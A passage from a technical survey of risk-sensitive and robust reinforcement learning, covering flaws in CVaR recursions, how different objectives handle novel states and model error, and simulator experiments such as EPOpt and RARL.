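At level 0.5 the moderate action is best, with a CVaR of 50, but the recursion never selects it. In the first state alone, the safe action is best at levels below 0.5, the bold action is best at levels above 0.5, and the two tie at 0.5. The recursion computes a value of 100 and returns one of these two actions, but each has a true CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss has no upper limit, because raising the stakes on the bold action makes it worse for the agent without causing the recursion to reject it.

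### What remains valid

The recursion still gives the correct CVaR of a policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. Under such a policy, the agent has nothing to choose after the adversary moves, so the recursion contains no maximum that could be misplaced. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the mistake went unnoticed.

The running-reward method is also unaffected, because its outer search over the threshold η and its choice of policy are both maximisations, and their order doesn't matter.

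Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α has a valid recursion over risk levels for the same reason. VaR is a quantile, the highest return that the agent fails to reach with probability at most α. To compute it one step at a time, the agent divides its allowed failure probability among the next states, finds the highest return it can secure in each, and takes the lowest of these. The agent, not an adversary, chooses the division to maximise the result. The choices of action and division are therefore both maximisations, so their order doesn't affect the result.

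In the first counterexample, VaR at level 0.3 ignores the worst 30% of runs. The gamble loses in only 20% of runs, so its VaR is 10. Playing safe pays 0 in half of runs, so its VaR is 0, and a VaR agent therefore gambles. At the same level, the gamble has a CVaR of −30, against 0 for playing safe. VaR favors the gamble because it ignores the size of the losses in the tail. Although VaR has the easier recursion, it is a poor substitute for CVaR where the size of a disaster matters.

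The recursion for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed in 2022, fares worse than the one for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that it can fail even for a fixed policy. At level α, EVaR is the lowest expected return over all models whose KL divergence from the nominal model is at most −ln α. Suppose two equally likely states have returns of 1 and 0, and α is 0.75. Within the KL limit, the adversary can lower the probability of the better state to 0.14, so EVaR is 0.14. But the recursion requires every new level to be at most 1, which keeps that probability at or above one third, so the result is 0.33. Hau and colleagues derive a corrected recursion for fixed policies, but using it to choose actions has the same problem as with CVaR.

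### The evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked why the recursion misjudges some policies and not others. They studied deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state and risk level, in tasks of finite length. The starting risk level determines how such a policy behaves, and therefore its true CVaR. The policy's *evaluation gap* is the difference between the recursion's value for the policy and this true CVaR. They prove that the gap is never negative.

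In the three-action example, the recursion can return the policy "bold at levels above 0.5, safe otherwise". Starting from level 0.5, the adversary does not change the probabilities of the two states, so the level in the first state stays at 0.5 and the agent plays safe there. The recursion's value is 100, the average of 0 and 200. The agent actually plays safe, which has a CVaR of 0, so the gap is 100.

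If the agent kept playing safe, the adversary could bring the value down to 0 by making the first state certain. But that would raise the level in that state to 1, where the policy prescribes the bold action, which has a high mean. The bold action therefore deters the adversary in the calculation, although the agent never takes it.

Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. The worst case for the agent's actual behaviour gives each complete run a multiplier, and the recursion can reproduce that worst case only if it can assign a risk level to every partial run such that:

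- the level starts at α and ends, for each complete run, at α times the run's multiplier;
- the next levels, averaged with the nominal probabilities, equal the current level;
- the policy, given the assigned level, takes the action that the run contains.

They prove that the gap is zero exactly when at least one worst case allows an assignment that meets all these consistency constraints. In the example, runs through the first state have a multiplier of 2 and must end at level 1. The safe action leads to a single outcome, so the averaging condition requires the level before it to be 1 as well. But the policy takes the safe action only at levels up to 0.5, so no assignment meets all the constraints. A policy that ignores the level automatically meets the last constraint, which independently confirms that the recursion evaluates such policies correctly.

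Some policies that do use the level also have no gap between their value in the recursion and their true CVaR. The policy "moderate at levels of 0.5 and above, safe below" has 50 for both, the best possible at level 0.5. In another case of the optimizer's curse, the algorithm chooses the other policy because the recursion overestimates its value as 100.

The constraints alone are not a practical check, because applying them requires knowing the worst case for the agent's actual behaviour, and therefore its true CVaR. Someone who has a policy from the algorithm can instead simulate it many times under the nominal model and compare the CVaR of those runs with the reported value. This can expose an overestimate, but it doesn't find the better policy the algorithm missed.

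### Three levels that need three different actions

One of the recursion's main attractions was the promise of a single policy that would be optimal from every starting level. Godbout and Durand show that this can be impossible, whatever algorithm computes the policy. In the three-action example, the best action is safe at level 0.25, moderate at level 0.5 and bold at level 0.75. Yet the risk level on reaching the first state is 0.5 in all three cases:

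- At level 0.25 with the safe action, the worst quarter of runs all start in the first state and make up half of its runs.
- At level 0.5 with the moderate action, the tail contains the half of the first state's runs that pay −100.
- At level 0.75 with the bold action, the tail contains the quarter of the first state's runs that pay −600 and another quarter that pay 600.

A single deterministic policy that chooses actions based on the state and level would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same level. Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about.

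The running-reward method handles the example because it keeps the information that the level discards. Its variable b, the amount still needed to avoid a shortfall, starts at the threshold η, which is 0, 200 and 600 for the three levels. With b = 0, the expected shortfall is zero only for the safe action. With b = 200, it is 150 for the moderate action and 200 for the other two. With b = 600, it is 300 for the bold action, 450 for the moderate one and 600 for the safe one. One table of actions for pairs (s, b) therefore covers all three levels, and only the threshold has to be found separately for each, although Godbout and Durand describe the method as limited to one starting level at a time.

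They still find risk levels appealing in practice because a bounded range is easier to divide into a grid. It remains open whether, for a chosen starting level, every history-dependent policy has a counterpart on the augmented states without an evaluation gap. If so, it might be possible to correct the algorithm for one level at a time.

### Equal values and different games

These counterexamples don't refute the equivalence between static CVaR and a robust objective. That equivalence applies to a game in which the agent commits to its whole policy before the adversary moves. The recursion solves a different game, in which the agent sees how much of the budget the adversary has used before choosing its next action.

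Such a game can be a sensible model when the agent has that information, as in the "lightning" model, where it can see each deviation. With CVaR, the agent usually has no deviation to observe, because the environment may follow the nominal model exactly and the altered probabilities are used only to calculate the score.

Iterated CVaR avoids the problem because its adversary has a separate limit at each step, so knowing the adversary's earlier choices wouldn't help the agent. With static CVaR, the adversary has one budget for all steps, so its earlier choices restrict its later ones, and an equality proved for each policy separately doesn't show how to choose among policies.

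### When the nominal model is slightly wrong

Even a correct algorithm optimises for the nominal model. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022) asked in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* when a risk-averse policy remains nearly optimal if that model is somewhat inaccurate. They studied Markov risk measures, a form of iterated risk, so their results do not cover static CVaR. Their single parameter θ describes everything the designer might get wrong, including the transition probabilities, the costs, the available actions and the degree of risk aversion.

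Shao and colleagues prove that if all these ingredients vary continuously with the state, the action and θ, the optimal value varies continuously with θ. A small enough error in the model therefore causes only a small error in the value. The optimal policy satisfies a weaker form of continuity. If the problem is monotone, meaning that a higher state never has a lower cost, they prove a similar result for values under weaker continuity conditions. Under stronger conditions, they also give explicit bounds on how fast the value can change.

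The first counterexample shows the difference between values and policies. Suppose the agent uses iterated CVaR at level 0.5, and let x be the probability that the gamble loses. In the first state, the gamble scores 100 − 300x for x up to 0.5, so the agent prefers it to the safe action only if x is below one third. With a nominal x of 0.4, the agent takes the safe action. If the true x is 0.32, gambling would have been better, but only by 4. The loss from choosing the wrong action is small near one third, even though the best action switches there, because the loss grows gradually from zero as x moves away from that point.

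Continuity alone does not say how small an error has to be. For iterated CVaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads to a simple bound. If the probabilities are wrong by at most ε in total variation, a single CVaR calculation changes by at most ε/α times the range of possible values. In the server example, an error of 0.01 changed a CVaR at level 0.05 by 42, which is exactly this limit for a range of 210. With rewards between 0 and 1, adding up the errors over a discounted run shows that the nominal policy falls short of the best policy for the true model by at most

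2γε / (α(1 − γ)²).

When γ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and no return exceeds 10, the bound on the loss is 0.18 for an agent that maximises the mean (α = 1), 1.8 at α = 0.1 and 3.6 at α = 0.05. The actual loss may be much smaller. But the bound grows in proportion to 1/α, so a designer who makes the agent more averse to chance needs a more accurate model to keep the same guarantee.

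## What each objective does in novel states

A novel state is one in which the agent has little or no data about what its actions lead to. This includes a familiar state in which the agent is considering an action it has rarely tried. A model still makes a prediction there, but little evidence supports it. Whether the agent is cautious depends on whether its objective can take into account outcomes that the nominal model rules out, and on whether the objective uses any record of how much data supports the prediction.

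### Outcomes outside the support

CVaR and entropic risk do not account for outcomes outside the nominal model's support, which is the set of outcomes it gives positive probability. As Godbout and Durand point out for CVaR, the adversary multiplies probabilities, so it cannot change a probability of zero. KL sets have the same limit, but L1 sets and some Wasserstein sets do not.

The earlier three-state backup had values of 10, 5 and 0, with nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding a crash state worth −100 with nominal probability 0 lowered the L1 worst case from 6 to −14, while CVaR at level 0.5 stayed at (0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = 6. The two objectives had given the action the same score but now differ by 20 points, although the nominal model's predictions have not changed.

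Stronger risk aversion doesn't solve this problem. As α falls, CVaR falls to 0, the worst outcome the model predicts, but no lower. Entropic risk has the same lower limit however large β becomes. Giving the crash a tiny positive probability helps only a little. If that probability is 0.0001, taken from the best state, CVaR at level 0.5 drops by 0.022, and it reaches −100 only at levels of 0.0001 or below.

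A risk-sensitive agent can be cautious in novel states if its designer fills the gaps in the model with a pessimistic default, for example that every untried action leads to the crash. The agent would then avoid untried actions, but so would an agent that maximised its expected return, because the caution comes from the model rather than the risk measure.

### Sets sized by data

An L1 set of fixed radius accounts for the crash but not for novelty. With a radius of 0.4, the action scores −14 after ten visits and after a million, as long as the observed frequencies are the same. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a thoroughly tested action to a barely tested one with the same estimated probabilities. The radius has to depend on the number of visits for the agent to prefer the thoroughly tested action.

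*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) describes this approach for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. At 95% confidence, for a single action with four possible next states, the earlier L1 bound gives a radius of 3.36/√n after n visits. The table assumes that the observed frequencies stay at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

| Visits | L1 radius | Most probability the crash can have | Robust value |
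|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.53 | −50.4 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −10.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 6.2 |

After two visits, the formula gives a radius of 2.37. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so the set includes every distribution and the robust value is −100. If another action gives a certain reward of 5, the agent prefers it until the first has about 3,800 visits. The agent doesn't need to be told which states are novel, because it can use the visit counts.

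Petrik and Russel use the term "safe return estimate" for the resulting high-confidence lower bound on a policy's true value. If the estimate is low, the people in charge know that the policy may perform badly and can collect more data or keep their current policy.

These sets are often far too pessimistic about events that have never happened. A thousand visits without a crash rule out a crash probability above 0.3% with 95% confidence, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05, but the L1 set still allows 5.3%. With the 0.3% limit alone, the worst-case value would be 7.7 instead of 2.2. The L1 set is looser because its radius has to cover errors in all four probabilities and in every direction. The radius also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n after n visits, while the limit for an event that has never occurred shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More states make the problem worse, because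 the bound contains a factor of about 2^S for S states. The number of visits that each action needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to S, and the size of the whole dataset grows roughly with S².

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are larger than necessary because they provide a guarantee that covers every policy and every possible value function at once, while the agent only needs a valid lower bound for the policy it will use. Their algorithm draws many models from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over models updated with the data. For the current value function, it finds the expected next-state value that all but a small share of these models exceed. It builds a set just large enough to include a distribution with an expected value that low, solves the robust problem, and repeats because the solution changes the value function. The final set can be much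 smaller than a confidence region and still give a safe estimate.

### Applying a risk measure to a posterior

A risk-sensitive agent can also react to novelty if it has a posterior. Suppose the agent knows that the three original states occur in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1 whenever there is no crash, so the only unknown is the crash probability q. The expected return is 8 − 108q. If the agent starts with a uniform prior on q, its posterior after n visits without a crash is proportional to (1 − q)ⁿ, with mean 1/(n + 2).

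The agent can now apply CVaR at level 0.5 to the models' expected returns, averaging 8 − 108q over the half of the posterior with the highest crash probabilities. The score is −7.0 after ten visits, 6.2 after 100 and 7.8 after 1,000. When the agent applied CVaR at the same level to outcomes under the observed frequencies, the score was 6 after each of these visit counts.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty involved:

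Var(R) = E_P[ Var(R | P) ] + Var_P( E[R | P] ).

The first term is the aleatoric variance, the scatter of returns within a model, averaged over the posterior. The second is the epistemic variance, the scatter of expected returns between models. The unfamiliar tool introduced at the start pays 6 if it works. Its success rate is 0.3 with probability 1/7 or 1 with probability 6/7, which gives an aleatoric variance of 1.08 and an epistemic variance of 2.16, for a total of 3.24. The familiar gamble has a variance of 225, all of it aleatoric. An agent that penalises total variance therefore picks the tool, but one that penalises only epistemic variance picks the gamble once the penalty on the tool exceeds its 0.4 advantage in expected payoff.

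If the agent uses the tool 100 times, the aleatoric variance of the average payoff falls to about 0.01, but the epistemic variance stays at 2.16 because the same unknown success rate applies to every use. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) considers the robust objective natural for policies that will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out. He adds that the objective may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely worst case.

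### One budget for the prior and the transitions

An agent that gets only one run has reason to care about both the risk of being in a bad environment and the risk of bad luck in a good one. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) covers both by applying static CVaR to the return of a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each state of this MDP includes the history of the run so far, which determines the agent's current posterior over environments, and the transition probabilities are averages over that posterior. The distribution of returns therefore includes both risks.

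Their central result describes the matching adversary. It may multiply the prior probability of each model by a factor δ, and the transition probabilities within that model by further factors ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_T. For every model and every run, these must satisfy

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_T ≤ 1/α.

The lowest expected return within this budget equals the CVaR. For the tool at level 0.5, the budget is 2. The adversary doubles the probability of the bad model from 1/7 to 2/7. This raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the expected payoff to 4.8, the same CVaR as before. The doubling uses up the budget for the bad model, so the adversary can't also make failures more likely within that model. Rigter and colleagues let the transition factors depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the prior contains a single model, their result reduces to Chow and colleagues'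 proposition, so here too the adversary may need memory for the equality to hold.

The support argument also applies to the prior over models. The adversary multiplies prior probabilities, so it can't use a model to which the prior assigns zero probability. The agent is therefore protected only against surprises that its prior allows for.

Including the history in the state also lets a Bayes-adaptive agent plan to run a test that sacrifices little reward and then act on the result. A standard robust agent has no reason to experiment during a run.

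Rigter and colleagues tested the approach on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units at even odds, if it has enough money. It doesn't know the probability of winning, and its prior has a mean of 10/11 but puts most of its weight near 1 or 0, so the game is probably very good but possibly terrible. The table gives results over 2,000 runs. The "average model" agents used a risk-averse planner that treated 10/11 as the known probability of winning.

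| Agent | CVaR at level 0.03 | CVaR at level 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive, level 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Average model, level 0.03 | 0 | 10.45 | 15.72 |
| Bayes-adaptive, level 0.2 | 0 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Average model, level 0.2 | 0 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Bayes-adaptive, maximises the mean | 0 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

At level 0.03, the Bayes-adaptive agent hardly ever bets, so it keeps its money. The average-model agent at the same level goes bankrupt in the worst 3% of runs because it underestimates the chance of repeated losses. If every round had an independent 1/11 chance of a loss, six losses in a row would happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, the chance is 1.9%, because a first loss makes it much more likely that the game is one of the terrible ones. At level 0.2, the two agents' CVaRs differ by less than one standard error, so using the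 average model does little harm in this game unless the agent is very cautious.

The second task was car navigation with four types of road, whose travel times the agent had to learn. At level 0.2, the Bayes-adaptive agent achieved a CVaR of 27.8, compared with 21.5 for the agent that maximised mean return and 20.4 for the average-model agent. Its mean return was 38.3, lower than the mean-maximising agent's 50.2. At level 0.03, a policy gradient method achieved a slightly higher CVaR than the new planner (23.9 compared with 23.5).

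In both tasks, every test environment came from the agent's own prior, so the results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The planner also relies on the risk-level recursion that Hau and colleagues proved can fail, and Godbout and Durand list the planner among the methods built on it. The scores come from simulated runs, not from the recursion's values, so they are valid for the policies tested, but the planner may have missed better policies.

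### Redrawing the model at every step

*RASR* extends "soft-robust" methods. Most of these apply a risk measure to the expected returns of the models in a posterior, so they ignore the randomness of returns within each model. *RASR* applies the same risk measure ψ to the returns within each model and then across the models, maximising ψ[ψ[R | P]].

Applying entropic risk at both levels with the same β gives the same result as applying it once to the merged distribution. CVaR lacks this property, so the earlier choice between the gamble and the tool depended on where the agent applied CVaR.

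*RASR* also assumes that the environment draws a new model from the posterior at every step, independently of the previous ones. The objective then reduces to ordinary risk-averse planning with the average model, which is easy to solve and has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the time. But the assumption also removes the connection between steps that makes ignorance dangerous over a long run. If the tool has a fixed but unknown success rate, two uses both fail with probability 1/7 × 0.7² = 0.07. If each use draws a new success rate, the probability is only 0.01. The average-model agents in the betting game made the same mistake. *RASR* presents the assumption as a computational convenience and leaves the case of a fixed unknown model to later work.

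Planning with the average model can still make an agent cautious about novelty. In the crash example, the average crash probability after ten visits is 1/12, and CVaR at level 0.5 over the merged outcomes is −12. The uniform prior gives the crash a nonzero probability, so CVaR can give it extra weight.

For practical use, the paper recommends entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which avoids entropic risk's dependence on the scale of the rewards. EVaR at level α is the maximum over β of the entropic risk plus (ln α)/β. A planner can therefore solve the entropic problem for a range of β values and keep the best result. If discounted returns span a range of 100 and a loss of 1 is acceptable, about 76 values are enough at α = 0.01.

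*RASR* compares its method with seven others on three standard problems, scored by EVaR at level 0.01. In a problem about swimming up a river, where the model uncertainty is small but has a large effect on the return, the new method scores 50 and a method that takes plain averages over both models and outcomes scores 7. In a population-control problem, the model uncertainty is large but makes little difference to the return. The new method scores −7,020 and the averaging method −7,259, while four methods that are averse only to model uncertainty score between −8,628 and −8,874. The lowest of these scores is from the algorithm that Petrik and Russell had proposed to reduce excessive caution. The tests favour the new method because they redraw the model at each step and score by EVaR, which it optimises. Still, the population problem shows that heavy caution about the model can make the worst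 runs worse as well as the average ones.

### How caution changes as data accumulate

Han and colleagues apply two layers of risk measure at every step of a run, the inner one to the outcomes under each model and the outer one to the results across the posterior. The table compares this with the other objectives in the crash example, for the case where no crash ever happens. It uses CVaR at level 0.5, and the rows that involve several models use the posterior for q.

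| Objective | 10 visits | 100 visits | 1,000 visits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of outcomes, observed frequencies | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Worst case, L1 radius fixed at 0.4 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Worst case, L1 radius set by data | −50.4 | −10.5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| CVaR of expected returns across models | −7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8 |
| CVaR of outcomes, average model | −12.0 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6 |
| CVaR of outcomes, then CVaR across models | −24.1 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6 |

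As data accumulates, the objectives that guard only against ambiguity approach 8, the ordinary expected return, unless their uncertainty set has a fixed size. Those that also guard against chance level off at 6. The 2-point difference is a penalty for the risk of ending up in the states worth 5 or 0, and more data doesn't make those outcomes less likely.

Han and colleagues prove that this happens in general for their agent. If every state is reachable from every other and the agent never stops exploring, the posterior converges to the true transition probabilities and the outer risk measure stops having any effect. Caution also slows learning. With CVaR in both layers, at levels α and α′, their bound on the data sufficient for a nearly optimal policy contains a term proportional to 1/(α²α′²), so halving either level quadruples that term.

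In one of their experiments, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet 1 on whether the next toss of all ten will give more heads or fewer. A tie counts as a loss. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. After seeing five heads, a bet on "more" wins with probability 0.63 and has an expected payoff of 0.27, so an agent that maximises the mean should bet. The CVaR of the bet at level 0.5 is −0.47, so an agent with that inner measure should abstain even when it knows the probabilities exactly.

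In a stock-keeping experiment, the two kinds of caution also lead to different ordering rules. With known demand probabilities, the agent that maximises the mean restocks to 8 units whenever it has 2 or fewer. An agent using CVaR at level 0.5 also restocks to 8, but does so whenever it has 4 or fewer. A robust agent with a KL set also reorders at 4, but only restocks to 7, because it plans for a different distribution of demand.

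In results averaged over 50 repetitions, the Bayesian agent reached the best policy for the training environment within 2,000 training steps in both problems, whether its outer measure was the mean or CVaR. The robust agents with KL and Wasserstein sets did not, because they kept planning for a worst case that the data had made implausible.

Losing this caution is a problem if the data come from an inaccurate simulator. Han and colleagues suggest stopping training early so that some uncertainty remains. This seems crude, because what the agent doesn't yet know about the simulator may have little to do with the simulator's errors. A set of fixed size addresses the problem more directly, but in Han and colleagues' tests with altered coins, such sets had an advantage only when the actual change matched the chosen radius.

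The paper also tests the method on market data by hedging one option on each of two Chinese share indices. The losses were 401 and 190 yuan with CVaR as the outer measure, 96 and 99 yuan with the mean, and 455 and 253 yuan with the standard Black–Scholes method. In both cases the extra caution about the model led to a larger loss than using the mean, but two options are far too few to establish which agent is better in general.

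### Where each kind of caution fails

A risk-sensitive agent fails when its model is confident and wrong. If the model predicts that an untried action is certain to lead to the state worth 10, every risk measure discussed here scores that action 10. This matters in practice because learned models usually produce a prediction for any input, including inputs far from their data. Researchers who work with fixed datasets often train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty, which helps only if the models disagree on novel inputs.

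A posterior can be overconfident too, especially if it shares evidence between states. In the navigation task of Rigter and colleagues, the agent has one distribution of travel times for each type of road. After driving many stretches of highway, it is nearly certain about travel times on all highways, including stretches it has never seen. This speeds up learning if highways are alike. But if one of them is flooded, the agent still treats it as familiar, and no choice of α corrects this.

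A robust agent fails when its uncertainty set leaves out the true model, for instance because the crash isn't on the set's fixed list of next states. In the example, the worst outcome the agent considers for an untried action is then 0, even when it has no data. If the only familiar action always returns −1, the agent prefers the untried one. Petrik and Russell also assume that the rewards are known, so their sets cover uncertainty about where an action leads but not about how bad it is to be there.

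A set broad enough to include every danger can stop the agent from acting at all. If all actions are new, they all have a worst case of −100, so the objective ranks them equally. If one alternative is familiar, the agent may choose it forever. In the example with a certain payment of 5, the robust agent will never make the 3,800 visits that would change its choice. If the crash is in fact impossible, the agent gives up 3 points each time by taking the payment instead of an expected return of 8.

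Someone else can supply the missing data, for instance from past records or supervised trials. The agent can also gather it by exploring, and the convergence proof of Han and colleagues requires that the rate of random actions never fall towards zero. But each random action exposes the agent to the outcomes its objective is meant to avoid.

A Bayes-adaptive agent can explore more selectively, because it weighs what it might learn from a test against what it might lose. At strict risk levels, it may still find no test worthwhile. In the betting game, the first bet loses with probability 1/11, whatever its size. Since this is more than 3%, the worst 3% of runs all contain that loss, and a loss makes further bets unfavourable. Never betting is therefore the best policy at level 0.03.

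## Simulator experiments with a wrong model

Researchers can directly test caution about model errors by introducing an error on purpose. They train a policy in one simulator, alter the simulator, and run the policy again without further training. Because they know exactly what changed, they can tell whether the agent's caution guarded against that change or happened to help by chance.

### Misplaced obstacles on a grid

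Chow and colleagues tested their CVaR algorithm on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. A simulated vehicle must reach a destination 48 cells from its start. The penalty is 1 for each move and 40 for a collision, which ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95. The simulator imitates noisy sensors and controls by sending the vehicle to a random neighbouring cell on 5% of moves.

The algorithm computed two policies on this map, one risk-neutral and one for CVaR at level 0.11. Chow and colleagues then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle, with probability 0.5, to a random neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

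| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Mean cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR at level 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The failure rate fell from over 30% to about 1%, while the cost of a successful run rose by 4%. The route lengthened by more than 4%, because the costs are discounted and a successful run can cost at most 20, however long it is. The two costs correspond to about 46 and 56 moves. The first figure is below the minimum of 48, so some detail of the published set-up must be wrong, but the cautious route seems to have been about a fifth longer.

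This success probably arose because the nominal model already includes slips of one cell, and a route that leaves room for such a slip also leaves room for an obstacle that has moved by one cell. Obstacles that moved five cells, or appeared in the middle of open ground, would have been a much harder test. The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary does not explain the success, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. On the training map, moving into a free cell has zero probability of causing a collision, so the adversary cannot reproduce the certain collision that follows once an obstacle has shifted into that cell.

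The number of failures also depends on this particular map. If shifts are equally likely in all four directions, an obstacle directly beside the route moves onto it with probability 1/8. A route that passes three such obstacles is blocked on 33% of altered maps, close to the failure rate of the risk-neutral policy. A blocked route makes nearly all 20 runs on that map fail, so the 400 runs are far from independent. If the 120 failures came from six blocked maps out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of blocked maps is 12% to 54%. The cautious policy's five failures are too few to come from even one fully blocked map, but 20 maps without a blockage are still compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The difference between the policies remains after this correction, but only for maps like this one.

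The flaw that Hau and colleagues later found in the recursion does not change the failure counts, but it means that the tested policy may not have been the best one for CVaR at level 0.11. A policy with a better CVaR might not have had fewer collisions on the altered maps. The flaw does not affect the risk-neutral policy, because at level 1 the adversary cannot change anything and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. The experiment included no robust MDP, so it can't show which kind of caution works better when obstacles are misplaced.

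### CVaR over an ensemble of simulators

On the grid, random slips gave the risk-sensitive agent something to be cautious about. Physics simulators are often nearly deterministic, so the designer has to supply the variation. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) did this by training on many simulators at once. Its experiments used two robots simulated in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. One was a one-legged hopper and the other a two-legged "half-cheetah", and both were rewarded for moving forward quickly.

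Each training iteration draws 240 simulators with different torso masses, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. For the hopper, the torso mass has a mean of 6 and ranges from 3 to 9. The current policy completes one run in each simulator. As usual with CVaR policy gradients, the algorithm learns only from the worst fraction ε of the runs, or 24 runs when ε = 0.1.

EPOpt's stated objective applies CVaR to the expected returns of the simulators, so it is averse to ambiguity. But the algorithm runs each simulator only once, so it cannot distinguish a bad simulator from bad luck in a good one, and in practice it applies CVaR to the merged distribution of outcomes. In the earlier choice between the familiar gamble and the unfamiliar tool, an agent following the stated objective would choose the gamble, while one trained by the algorithm would choose the tool. The difference probably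 matters little for these robots, because most of the variation in their returns comes from the physical parameters.

Hoppers trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly, while a policy trained with ε = 0.1 on a range of masses worked across almost the whole range. Rajeswaran and colleagues also measured returns over a grid of physical parameters for several values of ε, using percentiles of the returns to show how the policies did in their worst runs.

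| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

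Most of the improvement in the mean comes from training on an ensemble of simulators. The policy with ε = 1 maximises the average return over the simulators, and its mean is almost twice that of the policy trained on one simulator. CVaR greatly improves the bad runs. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 more than doubles the 10th percentile and lowers the mean by 5%. Mild caution didn't help, since both percentiles are lower at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 1.

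These tests varied the same parameters as the training. A harder test fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varied only the other three parameters, and then changed the mass during testing. The policy with ε = 0.1 still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had included different masses. Caution about known uncertainties therefore also helped with one that the designers had left out. That may be because a heavier torso affects the robot much as higher friction or stiffer joints do. If so, the same caution would not help against a different kind of danger.

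Rajeswaran and colleagues also updated the ensemble after each run in the target environment, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to simulators that predicted what happened. In one test, the target's mass and friction were far from the values that were likely under the initial ensemble. The hopper could move forward without falling after five runs in the target, and had a good policy after 11. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 runs. The updates worked because the ensemble varied mass and friction, the two parameters that were wrong.

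### Training against an adversary

An ensemble requires a list of everything that might differ. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), tried to avoid needing this list by treating every model error as an extra force. For example, higher friction acts like a force that opposes the motion at the point of contact. A second agent, the adversary, learns to apply forces that lower the first agent's return, such as a push on the hopper's foot. The two agents take turns learning, each while the other's policy stays fixed.

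RARL is a robust method, although its motivation is risk-sensitive. Pinto and colleagues begin with CVaR over expected returns under different models and replace the level α with a limit on the adversary's force. They argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower α, but they do not prove an equivalence. The adversary chooses its force at each state without seeing the agent's action and can use full strength at every step, so the resulting set of models is s-rectangular. A changed mass differs from this because it stays fixed throughout a run.

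The experiments covered five MuJoCo tasks, with 50 training runs per task. Without disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a two-legged walker. It scored slightly lower than ordinary training on the swimmer (354 against 358) and the hopper (3,590 against 3,614), and both methods scored 1,000 at balancing a pendulum. A purely cautious method should not gain when the environment is as expected, so the two higher scores suggest that the adversary also made training more effective. Pinto and colleagues connect this to hard-example mining, the practice of training a learner on the cases it finds most difficult.

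*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* then changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground. RARL kept higher returns than ordinary training for most combinations, and the advantage was especially clear for friction. It also did better against a newly trained adversary, which is less surprising because the agent had practised against similar opponents. The paper compared RARL only with ordinary training, so the results don't show whether RARL copes with a changed mass better than EPOpt does.

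The force limit is as hard to choose as the radius of an ambiguity set. If the adversary is too strong, it can always stop the agent, which then learns nothing useful. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises RARL and its successors for assuming that the designer has already tuned this set well, and proposes a method for cases where the adversary can create unrealistically hard conditions. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable.

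EPOpt has a similar problem because, like other CVaR policy gradient methods, it discards the best runs. Learning was unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues used small values of ε from the beginning, so in the tests above they used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 iterations.

### Robust fitted iteration

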